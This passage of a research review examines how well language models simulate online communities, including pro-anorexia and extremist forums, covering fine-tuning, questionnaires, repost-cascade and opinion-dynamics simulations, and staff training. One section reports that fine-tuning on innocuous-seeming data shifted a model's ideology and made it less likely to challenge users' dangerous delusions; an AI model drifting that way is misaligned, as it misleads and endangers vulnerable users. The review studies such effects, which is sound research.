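CommunityLM's predictions were right 97% of the time. A keyword search of the same tweets scored 93%, as did GPT-3 when prompted to answer as a Democrat or a Republican. The test had only 30 items, so the difference is about one item. Jiang and colleagues also found that 65% to 70% of the generated tweets they checked were copies of tweets in the training data, so using the models was partly an indirect way of searching that data.

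In Community-Cross-Instruct, the measured effect of training depends heavily on the baseline. The table shows the average share of answers that matched GPT-4o's. Guessing would match 25%.

| Model and subject | 300 comments in the prompt | Forum's name in the prompt | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, politics | 21.7% | 61.6% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.1, diet | 27.6% | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| GPT-3.5, politics | 45.3% | 51.2% | 58.8% |
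| GPT-3.5, diet | 59.1% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

Training on a community's posts worked much better than filling the prompt with comments, partly because Llama often responded to the long prompt with irrelevant text. Training usually did only slightly better than naming the forum, and once did slightly worse. The models had probably encountered these well-known forums in their original training, so training on posts should have a bigger advantage for an obscure or unnamed community.

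GPT-4o's answers are also a doubtful standard. People who knew the subject read the forums and answered a sample of the questions. They agreed with GPT-4o on 50% to 75% of them, depending on the forum, and on five out of ten for r/EDAnonymous. The trained Llama agreed with GPT-4o on 72% of the questions about that forum, but a simulation that always gave the human readers' answers would have agreed on only about half. A model may therefore score well because it has learned to reproduce GPT-4o's answers about the forum. The researchers tried to survey real members, but moderators immediately removed the questions and some forums banned the researchers' accounts.

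### Six communities on Twitter

*Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment* (Chu, He and colleagues, 2024) reports the fullest test on a fringe community. The researchers collected 2.6 million tweets about dieting, body image and eating disorders, posted by 557,000 users between October 2022 and March 2023. They used an algorithm to find clusters of users who often reposted one another, then merged similar clusters into six communities: pro-anorexia, opposition to the pro-anorexia community, keto and other diets, body image, healthy lifestyles, and weight-loss drugs. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3 on tweets from each community.

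Each copy learned from at most 10,000 of its community's tweets, although the pro-anorexia clusters had produced about a million. Chu and colleagues stripped out hashtags and emojis, then chose the tweets that another language model predicted best. This selection removes a lot of garbled text, but it probably also removes many posts with the coded words and deliberate misspellings that such communities use to evade moderators. They then tested the models against the selected tweets, so the tests could not show what the selection had lost.

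For comparison, a Llama 3 model not trained on the community's tweets received 250 of them in its prompt, each cut off after 20 tokens. Both versions wrote tweets on 27 topics. The researchers deleted incoherent tweets and near-copies of real ones, so memorised tweets cannot explain the results, though they might explain CommunityLM's.

A classifier then guessed which of the six communities each tweet came from. It correctly classified about 74% of real tweets it had not seen before, against about 17% by chance. Its F1 score was 0.53 for the trained models' tweets and 0.40 for the untrained model's. F1 and accuracy are slightly different measures, but training appears to have closed a little over a third of the gap between the untrained model and real tweets. A higher score does not necessarily mean the tweets are more realistic, because a caricature of a community can also be easy to recognise.

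Another test compared the meanings of real and generated tweets, using a distance that depends on both their average and their spread. Training reduced the distance for five communities, for example from 1.16 to 0.82 for the pro-anorexia community. For the weight-loss drugs community, it increased the distance from 0.90 to 1.99. Chu and colleagues do not explain this failure, which the average improvement across communities hides.

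An annotator who knew these communities well also compared 300 pairs of tweets and preferred the trained model's tweet in 248 of them (83%). The preference is clear, but it comes from one person, and a preferred tweet may still be a poor imitation.

The evidence about harmful content is much weaker. Two annotators labelled 360 tweets, a third of them real, and agreed on a category of harm for only 41. That leaves about 14 harmful tweets each for the real users, the trained models and the untrained model, which is too few to compare the types of harm. The annotators' agreement on whether a tweet was harmful at all was 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An automatic toxicity score can't replace their labels, because the tweets with the highest scores came from the community that opposes eating-disorder content.

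The study gives fairly good evidence that training captures a fringe community's language better than a prompt full of shortened tweets. It did not test a prompt with complete, carefully chosen tweets or one that only described the community.

### Giving the models a questionnaire

Chu and colleagues next gave the models questions from a screening questionnaire for eating disorders. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. Five of the questions produce a score from 0 to 100 for concern about weight and body shape. The pro-anorexia model scored highest, at 45.0, followed by the keto and diet model at 33.3. The other four scored between 13.3 and 16.7.

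This ranking is plausible, but the answers it is based on are often strange. The table converts each answer to points by spacing the options evenly from 0 to 100, which reproduces the published scores.

| Question | Pro-anorexia model | Keto and diet model |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about weight and shape compared with other people | A little less (25) | About the same (50) |
| Fear of gaining three pounds | Moderate (50) | Moderate (50) |
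| Most recent diet | About six months ago (33.3) | Never (0) |
| Importance of weight | More than most things (66.7) | More than most things (66.7) |
| Feels fat | Sometimes (50) | Never (0) |
| Average | 45.0 | 33.3 |

A typical member of a pro-anorexia community probably worries about weight at least as much as other people do. The models trained on communities for dieting, healthy lifestyles and weight-loss drugs all selected the answer that they had never been on a diet. All 30 of the six models' answers to these questions were among the first three options, although the questions had between four and seven. The models may be biased towards options near the top of a list. Reversing the order of the options would be an easy way to test this.

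The study also reports three yes-or-no signs of risk, but some of those results do not follow from the published answers. The model for the community opposed to eating disorders gave the answer "moderately afraid" about gaining weight, which should have counted as a sign of risk but did not. Three models gave identical answers about purging, exercise and fasting, yet the study marked only the keto model as positive.

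Even if the model gave sensible answers, its scores would not measure illness among the community's members. The questionnaire's weight-concern scale is useful because researchers followed real people over time and found that high scores predicted eating disorders. Nobody has shown that a language model's score predicts anything about the people whose posts trained it. Chu and colleagues did not screen any members, so a typical member could score 30 or 80 when the model scores 45. The model's score also doesn't show how many members are ill, and some people who repost pro-anorexia material may be recovering or merely curious.

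The questionnaire can distinguish the models because some of the differences between their training texts carried over into their answers. A moderator might learn as much by reading a sample of the tweets. Chu and colleagues see the method as a way to identify communities that need attention from human moderators, and they acknowledge that it could lead to false diagnoses, which might harm a wrongly labelled community. They also suggest that the keto community may be a gateway to eating disorders, but a model's answers are poor evidence for this when they include the claim that it has never dieted.

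### Later tests of training

No later study appears to have screened members of such a community and compared them with a trained model. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) instead examines whether a simulated patient's psychology stays stable during a long conversation. Most other recent work has used ordinary communities, and training looks less reliable there than in Chu and colleagues' results.

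For *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) collected 16 million comments from 112 forums about life in cities. They grouped users in five ways, trained models on the groups, and tested the ten largest groups under each definition. When each group was a forum, a classifier recognised the group behind a generated comment with an F1 score of 0.26, compared with about 0.10 by chance. When users were grouped by what they wrote about, the score was only 0.13. But grouping by topic produced text that resembled real text more closely overall, scoring 0.21 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.08 for grouping by forum.

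The most recognisable comments were therefore the least realistic. Exaggeration would produce this pattern, but Ghaffari and colleagues did not test for it directly. If the same happens with extremist forums, a researcher who picks the model whose posts are easiest to attribute to the forum may be picking the one that exaggerates the forum most.

In their study of ordinary social media users, Pagan and colleagues tested several additions to the prompt before testing training. Adding ten of a user's own replies made the imitation harder for a classifier to detect, and so did adding relevant earlier posts. Training on top of these tended to help models that had already learned to follow instructions, but it made some of the others easier to detect. Münker and colleagues found that training clearly improved imitated replies in English but barely improved original posts.

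These results may be compatible with those of Chu and colleagues. Pagan and colleagues' prompts contained posts by the person the model was imitating, chosen partly for relevance, while the prompts about eating disorders contained mostly random fragments from a whole community. Training seems to help most when the alternative is a poor prompt.

The choice of training posts also affects how hostile the simulation is. In *Evaluating the Realism of LLM-powered Social Agents*, Buitrago López, Ortega Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared 58,555 real reactions to Spanish news stories with the same number of generated ones. Before training, the models produced far too little hate speech. After training, Mistral 7B came closest to the real reactions in sentiment and meaning but produced too much hate speech. The excess may have come from the training data, for which the team deliberately selected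 hateful examples because the models otherwise rarely produce such language. For example, if 10% of a forum's posts are hateful but 40% of the training posts are, a model that closely matches its training data will produce about four times too much hate speech.

Training on something other than posts may do more to reduce flattening. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) reports that training on data from only 30 participants made simulated answers more varied and made the relationship between stated values and actions more like that in real people. Posts rarely show both what a person believes and what they do. But the participants were not members of a fringe community.

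### Partisan comments that people believe

Outsiders may find a trained model convincing whether or not it is accurate. In *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama 2 on comments and replies from 16 Reddit forums, including r/trump, r/conspiracy and r/flatearth. Sixteen people then rated replies to ten comments without knowing which replies came from a model. On a scale from 1 (artificial) to 5 (highly credible), the trained model averaged 3.87 when its prompt named the forum and the discussion, compared with 3.71 for real replies.

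With so few raters and comments, the difference of 0.16 could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that raters found the trained model about as believable as real users. The most provocative replies, averaging 4.03 out of 5, came from an untrained model with the same kind of prompt, so training does not explain why the replies were inflammatory. The study's descriptions of the training also contradict each other on basic points, which makes the result harder to trust or repeat.

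A reply can also be believable without being faithful to the community it imitates. The researchers pooled forums with opposing views, such as r/conspiracy and r/skeptic, and asked raters whether a reply seemed human, not whether a member of that forum would have written it.

Pazzaglia and colleagues noticed that their model tended to give increasingly extreme replies in polarised discussions. Similarly, Tech Policy Press' *New Research Finds Large Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Bias* describes experiments in which training on partisan text made models roughly five times as hostile to outsiders in general. Some of that hostility may be accurate, since partisans do attack their opponents, but it is an error if the model also attacks groups that the real partisans have nothing against.

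### Beliefs that nobody posted

Training can change the opinions a model expresses on subjects the training text never mentions. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 answers to economics questions. The answers favoured free markets, but were factually defensible and academic in tone, and mentioned no parties or politicians. The trained model moved to the right on unrelated topics such as criminal justice and the environment. When asked about Black people, it played down discrimination as a cause of racial disparities. A model trained on left-leaning answers to the same questions moved to the left, and in one reply it argued that redistributing power usually requires violence or a credible threat of it.

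Graham and colleagues trained another model on 100 conversational answers that favoured country music. It scored 0.65 on a test of extreme right-wing views that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 for the original GPT-4.1. A further model, trained on accurate food safety advice rewritten in the style of a wellness magazine, became more credulous about health and alternative medicine and less likely to challenge users' dangerous delusions. Because the advice was accurate, the style must have caused the change.

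Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what kind of person would write the training text, then answers other questions as that person, though they have not established the cause. Putting five of the training examples in a prompt produced most of the shift in economic opinions but much less of the shift on other subjects, especially for the right-leaning examples. Prompting may therefore reproduce a community's views on its own subject with fewer unwanted changes to the model's other answers.

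Suppose a forum's archive is entirely about aircraft trails, which its members believe are a secret spraying programme. A model trained on the archive might imitate a generic conspiracy believer and reject vaccines in 90% of its answers, when only 40% of the real members reject them. Its posts about aircraft could still match the archive perfectly. Comparing the model with the archive would not reveal the error, because the archive contains nothing about vaccines. This matters because researchers often build simulations to ask questions that the archive does not answer.

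Some spillover is accurate, because people who favour free markets are more likely than others to hold conservative views on crime. Graham and colleagues compared their trained models with the original GPT-4.1, not with real people who hold the same economic views, so they cannot say how much of the shift is wrong. The shift was small on the survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used. On a measure of partisan leaning, where higher numbers are further left, the original model scored 0.05, the right-leaning model 0.01 and the left-leaning model 0.07.

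It is also uncertain how strongly the finding applies to community posts. Most of the training examples were answers that another language model had written to express a consistent position, whereas a real forum contains disagreements, jokes and digressions. Mixing in an equal amount of general text weakened the effect. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift across topics, while the right-leaning model still differed significantly on only two of ten topics. The shifts were smaller in Google's Gemma 3 than in GPT-4.1. However, an extremist forum's posts express a much more obvious identity than answers about economics do.

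One way to test whether training on some topics helps a model predict a forum's opinions on others is to remove all the forum's posts on one topic, train the model on the rest, and ask it about the missing topic. He and colleagues ran a version of this test, training models on some topics and questioning them about others. Depending on the model and subject, the trained models scored between 1.6 percentage points lower and 2.6 points higher than models given only the forum's name. The answers were scored against GPT-4o's, which are themselves imperfect.

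## Do simulated communities react and spread content like real ones?

Besides what a community believes and how it writes, a moderator usually needs to know how members will react to news, whether they will share a hateful post, and whether they will calm down or grow more extreme as they talk. A simulation can get every opinion right and still get this behavior wrong, as in the hypothetical forum where the simulated veterans stayed to complain about a new rule while the real ones left.

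### Reactions to the news

In *HANDLE WITH CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) built a test called CARE (Community-Aware Reaction Evaluation) from Reddit posts that linked to news articles about Covid-19 in 2020. For each post they collected up to five of the most upvoted direct replies, 9,947 in total from 207 communities. Two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then wrote one reply to each post. GPT-5 labelled the tone of every real and simulated reply, and the researchers converted the tones into positive, negative or neutral attitudes.

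Most of the 207 communities are not fringe. Wen and colleagues chose forums, such as r/UpliftingNews, that discussed Covid regularly and shared many articles with other forums.

Adding the community's name to the prompt made the simulation better at ranking communities by how negative they were on average and by how much their attitudes varied. Its results on single articles changed much less.

| Method | Correct attitudes | Ranking of articles |
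|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, article only | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, community named | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, article only | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, community named | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Random tone | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Tone of the most upvoted real reply | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The middle column gives the share of cases in which the simulated attitude matched the real one. People who reply to the same article disagree, so even the most upvoted real reply scores only 0.68. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.63 without knowing the community, which left little room for improvement. The last column shows how well each method ranked articles from worst to best received, where 1 is a perfect ranking. There was plenty of room for improvement on this measure, and naming the community brought both models to only a little over half of the real reply's score.

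A model can match how often a community uses a tone, such as sarcasm, without using it in the right replies. About 22% of the real replies were sarcastic, compared with 37% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies when it had only the article. When the prompt also included the community's description of itself and told the model to reason step by step, its share of sarcastic replies fell to 22%. But the share of replies whose tone matched a real one also fell, from 36% to 31%.

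The gains were also uneven. Naming the community made Gemini 2.5 Pro's tone more accurate for 79 communities and less accurate for 85. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, tone improved for 95 and got worse for 75. Wen and colleagues did not try to explain which communities gained. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since each community had only about eleven posts and the models wrote one reply to each post.

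Giving the model a community's name might help more when the community is an extremist forum, because the forum's reaction to an event such as a terrorist attack may be the opposite of the public's. It might also help less, if the model learned about the forum mainly from outsiders. CARE covers mostly ordinary communities, so it can't show which is true.

An older experiment came closer to simulating a fringe forum. *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo, 2025) used 2016 threads from r/HillaryClinton and from r/The_Donald, which some researchers class as fringe. The researchers removed the last comment in each thread and had GPT-4 write it instead, using the original commenter's comments from the previous year. In r/The_Donald, 22% of the users' histories opposed Donald Trump, but opposition almost vanished from the generated comments.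 Even when the researchers supplied an invented history that strongly opposed the forum's candidate, fewer than 30% of the generated comments opposed the candidate. No version of the prompt produced more than about 1% violent comments.

GPT-4 also did the labelling, and newer models may behave differently. If the pattern persists, though, a simulated forum would have almost no internal opposition, so a researcher could not use it to test whether a new rule would split the members.

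### How hate spread on Bluesky

A cascade is the chain of reposts that starts from a single post. Huang studied three hateful cascades on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. One attacked transgender people, one Muslims and one diversity programmes, and each involved between 2,200 and 3,000 users. For comparison, Huang also studied a harmless entertainment post with about 3,900 reposts. GPT-4o-mini labelled more than 97% of the people who reposted the hateful posts as hostile to the target group. These people were much closer to an extremist community than the participants in most simulation studies, though they did not all belong to a single one.

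In the simulation, each agent represented one real user. GPT-4o-mini received the post, the user's profile, and the number of accounts the user followed that had already reposted it. The model estimated the probability that the user would repost, and the agent reposted with that probability.

Huang found that the agents could tell hateful content from harmless content. Between 98% and 100% of the simulated reposters were hostile when the post was hateful, and none were when it was harmless. Simulations with fixed rules cannot make this distinction because they do not read the post. But the result is less impressive than it looks, because nearly everyone in the hateful networks was already hostile, so almost any selection of them would be too. A harmless post also has no target group to be hostile to. On the hateful cascades, the fixed rules came slightly closer to the real share of hostile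 users, with an average error of 0.7 percentage points compared with 1.0 for the agents.

A simple rule also did better than the model agents on the toxicity pattern, which concerns whether hate spreads between similar people. Huang calculated the share of repost links that joined users with the same level of past engagement with hateful content, then subtracted the same share among follower links. The result was positive in two of the three hateful cascades (0.056 and 0.102), slightly negative in the third (−0.011) and clearly negative for the harmless post (−0.097). A rule that based each user's chance of reposting on their past engagement with hate was off by 0.014 on average, compared with 0.079 for the model agents.

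The rule had an advantage because Huang built it around a pattern already found in the same data. The agents had help too, since they were told that hostile users with a history of engaging with hate repost inflammatory content at high rates. The agents were more accurate about the shape of the cascades, measured by the average number of steps between two users. Their error was 0.73 steps, compared with about 1.06 for the fixed rules.

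The wording of the task had a much larger effect than the choice between agents and rules. In the pilot, Huang asked the model to play each user. The model's refusals reversed the pattern of sharing, so the simulated users amplified hateful content at rates of 0% to 5% and harmless content at 92%. Asking the model to predict what each user would do removed the reversal. Researchers who need only a forecast therefore have a good reason to ask for one directly instead of having the model speak as a community member.

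Even with the better prompt, the simulation missed most of the spread. A post could travel only along follower links between people who had reposted it in reality. If every link had carried the post, it would still have reached only 8% to 24% of the people in the hateful cascades, compared with 87% in the harmless one. Most people must have found the hateful posts some other way, and Huang suspects it was through Bluesky's recommendation feeds, which the simulation left out.

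The real-world regularities were fragile too, and each of the main ones held in only three of the six cascades Huang examined. In the first three, almost all reposters were hostile, 84% to 93% of them reposted directly from the original post, and no chain was longer than six steps. Huang then examined three other hateful posts. Only 1% to 20% of their reposters were hostile, and the longest chains had 24 to 38 steps. In one case, 55% of the reposters supported the group under attack and were presumably sharing the post to condemn it.

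Huang suggests that coded hate circulates among sympathisers, while open hate provokes condemnation. This is plausible, but it rests on six posts, and Huang drew the distinction after seeing the results. A simulation built on the first three cascades could misrepresent widespread protest against a hateful post as support for it.

### Moderation inside the simulation

Huang used the same agents to try out four kinds of moderation. The table shows the simulated change in the number of reposts.

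| Measure | Hateful cascades | Harmless cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 10% of users most engaged with hate | 7.5% to 12.9% fewer (two cascades) | 5.7% fewer |
| Hold the post for six hours | 42% fewer | 13% fewer |
| Block reposts of reposts | 11.7% fewer | 74% fewer |
| Add a warning label | 19.6% more | 29.7% fewer |

Huang considers the first measure the most promising but presents all of the results as hypotheses for platforms to test, and this caution is justified. The third hateful cascade, whose users had few links to one another, grew when the simulation removed the most engaged users. In the other two, removing 10% of the users cut reposts by roughly 10%. Removing a random 10% might have had the same effect, so the result does not show that the choice of users made a difference.

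The simulation of the six-hour hold deletes every repost from the first six hours. Its figure therefore depends on the strong assumption that nobody who would have seen the post in those hours comes across it later.

The warning label had the most surprising effect. The growth came mainly from one cascade, which became 29% to 48% larger with every wording and position Huang tried, while another barely changed. Huang compares this to the "implied truth" effect, in which warnings on some posts make people trust posts without them, but that does not explain why a labelled post would spread further. The instructions may be responsible, because they described hostile users as reposting inflammatory content, and the label marked the post as inflammatory. Real users might react in the same way, but the simulation is not evidence that they would.

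### A month on a simulated Voat

Each Bluesky agent made only one decision, whether to repost. Tomašević and colleagues simulated 30 days of a whole forum, Voat's technology section.

The simulated forum was close to the real one in size. In an average month, it had 610 users and 593 opening posts, compared with 591 and 569 on the real forum. Almost every topic in the simulated threads (99.6%) had a counterpart on the real forum. But much of this similarity was built into the simulation, because Tomašević and colleagues used Voat's records to set how many users arrived and how often they posted, and the agents discussed links that real users had shared.

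The simulation was less accurate about features that nobody had set in advance, such as how much a few users dominated the forum. In a typical month, the most active 1% of the real forum's users, about six people, wrote 30% of its opening posts, while the top 1% in the simulation wrote 5%. The real forum had a small core of closely connected users, about 5% of its main network, while the simulated core was nearly four times as large and more loosely connected. Pairs of real users were also more likely to talk to each other repeatedly.

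These errors matter for moderation. Banning the six most active users would remove about 30% of the real forum's opening posts but only 5% of the simulated forum's, assuming nobody took their place. A moderator who relied on the simulation would wrongly conclude that the ban was hardly worthwhile.

Two design choices probably contributed. Each agent could take at most ten actions in a simulated hour, and usually had a much lower limit, so none could post as much as the real forum's heaviest users. The agents also had no long-term memory, so they could not form friendships or hold grudges.

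The researchers assigned each persona a toxicity level, and the prompt told the model how aggressive to be at that level. In all 30 runs, agents with higher levels wrote more toxic text, but this shows only that the model followed its instructions. The agents also put too much toxicity in opening posts and too little in comments, which is better evidence of how they behave because they weren't instructed to do so. Hostility didn't build up as simulated threads grew longer, which is unsurprising because the agents saw only the last few messages.

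### Drift towards neutral positions

Agents in many simulated communities become more moderate just by talking to each other. Barolo also describes this drift toward consensus among safety-trained models, but *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* found it in models without safeguards too, so safety training cannot be the whole explanation.

That study created 100 agents based on Twitter users who had discussed Italy's 2022 election. The agents posted and replied for 21 simulated days, and after each day the model updated active agents' opinions on four issues, including immigration and nuclear energy. Opinions generally moved towards neutral with both models, regardless of how posts were recommended.

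The researchers also calculated how opinions would change under the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard formula from long before language models:

new opinion = s × (average opinion of contacts) + (1 − s) × (own starting opinion)

Here s is a person's susceptibility to influence, from 0 to 1. Someone who starts at +1 (strong support), has a susceptibility of 0.6 and has contacts who average 0 moves to 0.4. Because the formula only averages, it can never move anyone beyond the most extreme starting opinion. It also produced a drift towards neutral, usually more smoothly than the language model agents, which tended to change in sudden jumps or not at all. On civil rights, for example, a centrist coalition moved to full approval while the others stayed where they were.

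The drift may therefore come partly from the design, in which agents read posts by agents with different views and then reconsider their own. The study had no record of how the real users' opinions changed, so it cannot show how much of the drift was unrealistic. Its other comparisons with real data were mostly inconclusive. Around 91% of the correlations for replies within a coalition were not statistically significant, but each was calculated from only four coalitions, and a correlation across four points must exceed 0.95 to be significant.

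If a simulated extremist forum drifts in this way, its members will become less hostile whatever the moderator does. Suppose hostility falls from 4.5 to 3.5 on a five-point scale after a simulated quarantine. It might have fallen just as far without one, so the researcher has to run the same forum with and without the quarantine and compare the results.

Other simulated networks split into camps instead, and the wording of the personas can be enough to cause this. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, turned answers from an American election survey into personas for up to 500 agents on a Twitter-like platform. With full personas, Democrats and Republicans formed almost completely separate networks. The researchers then removed the lines stating whom each agent loved or hated, which party it supported and how it had voted, but kept its general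 ideology and main concerns. Links between the parties rose towards the levels in real political networks on Twitter. In one such network, of American legislators, 21.5% of links crossed party lines.

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the personas make politics too salient. A survey asks everyone about politics, including people who rarely think about it, but a persona turns each answer into an instruction that always applies. Adding non-political interests did not help, and no version of the personas matched all the real benchmarks. These personas represented ordinary partisans, and personas for extremists are even more likely to list hatreds. If a simulated extremist forum cuts itself off from everyone else, that may therefore be only a result of the prompts.

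### Five extremists among 99 others

The choice of model can also affect how much opinions in a simulated group converge. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) simulated groups of ten agents discussing subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. On a scale from −1 to 1, the standard deviation of their opinions started at 0.47 and fell to 0.34 with GPT-4.1 and to 0.16 with Claude Opus 5.

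The researchers also had the agents answer the same questions repeatedly without hearing from one another. GPT-4.1's agents then moved apart, to 0.60, while Claude Opus 5's agents converged to 0.14. Discussion had therefore brought GPT-4.1's agents together, but Claude Opus 5's agents would have converged without it. When each of their personas was firmly committed to one side, they all stayed on that side without discussion, but 40% had left it after discussion. The topic was an ordinary policy dispute, and the study did not include people.

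In an October 2026 experiment, Chen and colleagues placed five "extremists" in such a group, among 99 ordinary agents, during a simulated congressional election. The extremists were agents that never moved from an extreme position. They supported an outsider candidate and spread claims of election fraud. Every agent rated from 1 to 7 how willing it was to do six things, such as voting or sharing an unverified claim. The table shows how far the average rating moved towards the extremists' position.

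| Model | All agents, after one round | All agents, at the end | The 99 ordinary agents, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.85 | 2.78 | 2.72 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.84 | 2.89 | 2.83 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.89 | 2.86 | 2.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.53 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

A shift of 2.8 points is almost half the width of the scale. The average willingness of DeepSeek's agents to share the unverified claim rose from 1.8 to 5.6. Claude's agents at first moved nearly as far as the others, but most of the change disappeared in the second round. There were no refusals, so they cannot explain the difference.

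The experiment is weak evidence of how real extremists influence people. The prompt fixed the simulated extremists' answers in advance, so they were bound to influence others more than others influenced them. Real extremists sometimes soften, quarrel or leave. The experiment also had no human comparison group, and the simulated network never changed, whereas real people can block an extremist or stop listening.

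The extremists may not have caused the whole shift. Chen and colleagues measured it against a survey taken before the agents interacted, and did not run the same election without extremists. The experiment on car subsidies showed that some models' agents change their answers even when nobody is trying to persuade them. In a second scenario, about a financial crisis, the number of extremists made almost no difference. One extremist moved the ordinary agents by 2.79 points, five by 2.80 and ten by 2.76. Perhaps a single alarming message is enough to convince everyone, or perhaps the description of the crisis caused most of the shift.

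A third test did include a run without extremists. The agents repeatedly played the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the extremists never cooperated. With GPT-5.5, the cooperation rate was 95% without extremists and 83% with them. The five extremists' own choices account for about 5 points of that 12-point drop, so the ordinary agents must have become less cooperative too. This is better evidence that extremists can change a simulated group, although refusing to cooperate in a game is very different from political extremism.

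The clearest result is how much the models differ. A researcher using GPT-5.5 would conclude that five fanatics can win over a community in a single round, while one using Claude Sonnet 4.6 would conclude that the community is briefly shaken and then largely recovers. Only data from a real community could show which model is more accurate.

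## What can simulated extremists be used for?

Some uses of simulated extremists don't depend on knowing how a real community would react. Organisations use or propose to use simulated people to train staff, supply examples for programs that detect hate speech, try out messages and rules, and test whether chatbots respond safely to people at risk. The same error may ruin a forecast but hardly matter in a training exercise, or the reverse.

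### Practice conversations

A teacher who hears a pupil repeat a neo-Nazi slogan, or a social worker whose client starts to talk about revenge, may never have practised such a conversation. Training courses were using fixed stories to prepare people for these conversations long before language models could hold one. The University of Kent offers teachers, child protection professionals and others three simulations about radicalisation, extremism and hate crime. In one, *Zak at University*, players follow a student's posts and messages on a social media timeline and look for early signs of grooming. In another, a boy in his first term at secondary school gives away private information in a video diary, and somebody begins to groom him through online games.

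With a fixed story, every trainee sees the same warning signs and an expert can check every line in advance. Following Zak's timeline teaches people to recognise grooming, but it doesn't teach them how to talk to him. A model-driven persona could answer whatever the trainee says, and the trainee could fail and start over with a different approach without hurting anybody.

Very few trials, if any, have had staff practise on an extremist simulated by a language model. *Chatbots to strengthen democracy* (Siegert, Nehring and colleagues, 2025) describes what may be the nearest example on a fringe subject, a seminar that uses chatbots to train people to recognise the argumentation techniques of science denial. A simulated denier does not have to resemble any particular group of deniers for this purpose, as long as it uses the techniques in a recognisable way.

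Interviewing children is a closer parallel to talking with a guarded or hostile person, because what the child says depends heavily on how the adult asks. Tuggener and Niehaus describe Virtual Kids, a Swiss project in which trainee criminal investigators question a simulated child who may have been sexually abused. Each simulated child has a personality, a memory of the events under investigation, and some memories of harmless things, such as hobbies, that the trainee can use to build trust.

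Forensic psychologists write three versions of that last memory. One is true but has some ambiguous details, one tends to confirm false suspicions, and one contains outright falsehoods. They also defined 12 categories of inappropriate question, such as questions that pressure the child. A separate program checks each of the trainee's questions against these categories. Each inappropriate question lowers the child's truthfulness, and when it falls below a set level, the system replaces the true memory with a less reliable one. A trainee who pushes too hard therefore gets a false account, and learns this from a feedback screen after the interview.

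The language model generates the conversation, but the psychologists' rules determine the effects of bad questioning. This avoids the uncertainty about how a model will react when it plays a character. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) takes a similar approach to training counsellors for a child helpline. Its system combines a language model with a "belief-desire-intention" program, which keeps an explicit record of what a character believes, wants and plans to do.

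The evidence on learning is encouraging but limited. Tuggener and Niehaus cite a 2022 pooled analysis by Pompedda and colleagues, which found that giving trainees feedback improved their interviews with simulated children. Those experiments measured skill in further simulated interviews, which is easier to improve than skill with real children. Tuggener and Niehaus report only that early users of Virtual Kids generally liked it, and they leave its effect on learning to later studies.

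Counselling has used simulated clients for longer, but basic comparisons with human role-players are still recent there too. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026) describes itself as the first study to directly compare practice conversations with human and simulated clients using a standard set of categories for what counsellors and clients do. It cites earlier work in which model-driven role-play was structured and engaging but differed from human role-play in spontaneity and in how it adapted to context.

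To apply the method of Virtual Kids to extremism, a designer could write a persona who opens up when the trainee asks about his life and shuts down when the trainee lectures him. Getting the language right would be easier than knowing whether real people in that position react that way. Forensic psychologists know far more about how leading questions affect children than anyone knows about how a young incel reacts to a social worker. *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* (Blasiak, 2026) reports on workshops with people who work in preventing and countering violent extremism (P/CVE). They said the field has no shared approach to early contact with someone at risk, to assessing them, or to deciding when to escalate. Without agreement on what a good conversation looks like, the feedback screen has no firm standard for judging trainees.

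Models also tend to be poor at simulating the behaviour that trainees most need to practise on. *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025), which introduces a simulated patient for training counsellors, notes that resistant and deceptive patients are hard to simulate but crucial for good training. Extremists are likely to pose the same problem, given how badly models played deceitful villains and how open-minded their conspiracy believers were. If a persona drops its hostility after two sympathetic sentences, the trainee will conclude that this is enough, and may give up too early on a real person who needs months of conversation.

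*Roleplay-doh* (2024) argues that practice with simulated partners carries over to real life only if they behave like the people trainees will meet there. It therefore has experienced counsellors guide the simulated patient and turns their advice into written principles that the model must follow. Former extremists and the people who counsel them could do the same for an extremist persona. Such advisers are scarce, but a training course needs only a handful because they don't have to be a representative sample.

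A convincing trial would test trainees on someone other than the persona. For example, half of a group of social workers could practise with the model while the other half studied a fixed story such as Zak's. Each social worker would then talk to a trained actor, and assessors who did not know how each had trained would score the conversation. If the first group's scores rose from 50 to 70 with the model but only from 50 to 52 with the actor, the group would mostly have learned how to handle the model.

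### Synthetic posts for training classifiers

Classifiers that detect hateful or extremist posts learn from labelled examples. Good examples are hard to get because they are rare in ordinary text, platforms delete them, and sharing them may expose the people who wrote them or the people they attack. A language model can write thousands in an afternoon and fill gaps in the real data, for instance by producing posts about an out-group that hardly appears there. CREST's *Automatically generating counter speech* notes that scholars see a role for language models in both identifying and answering hate speech.

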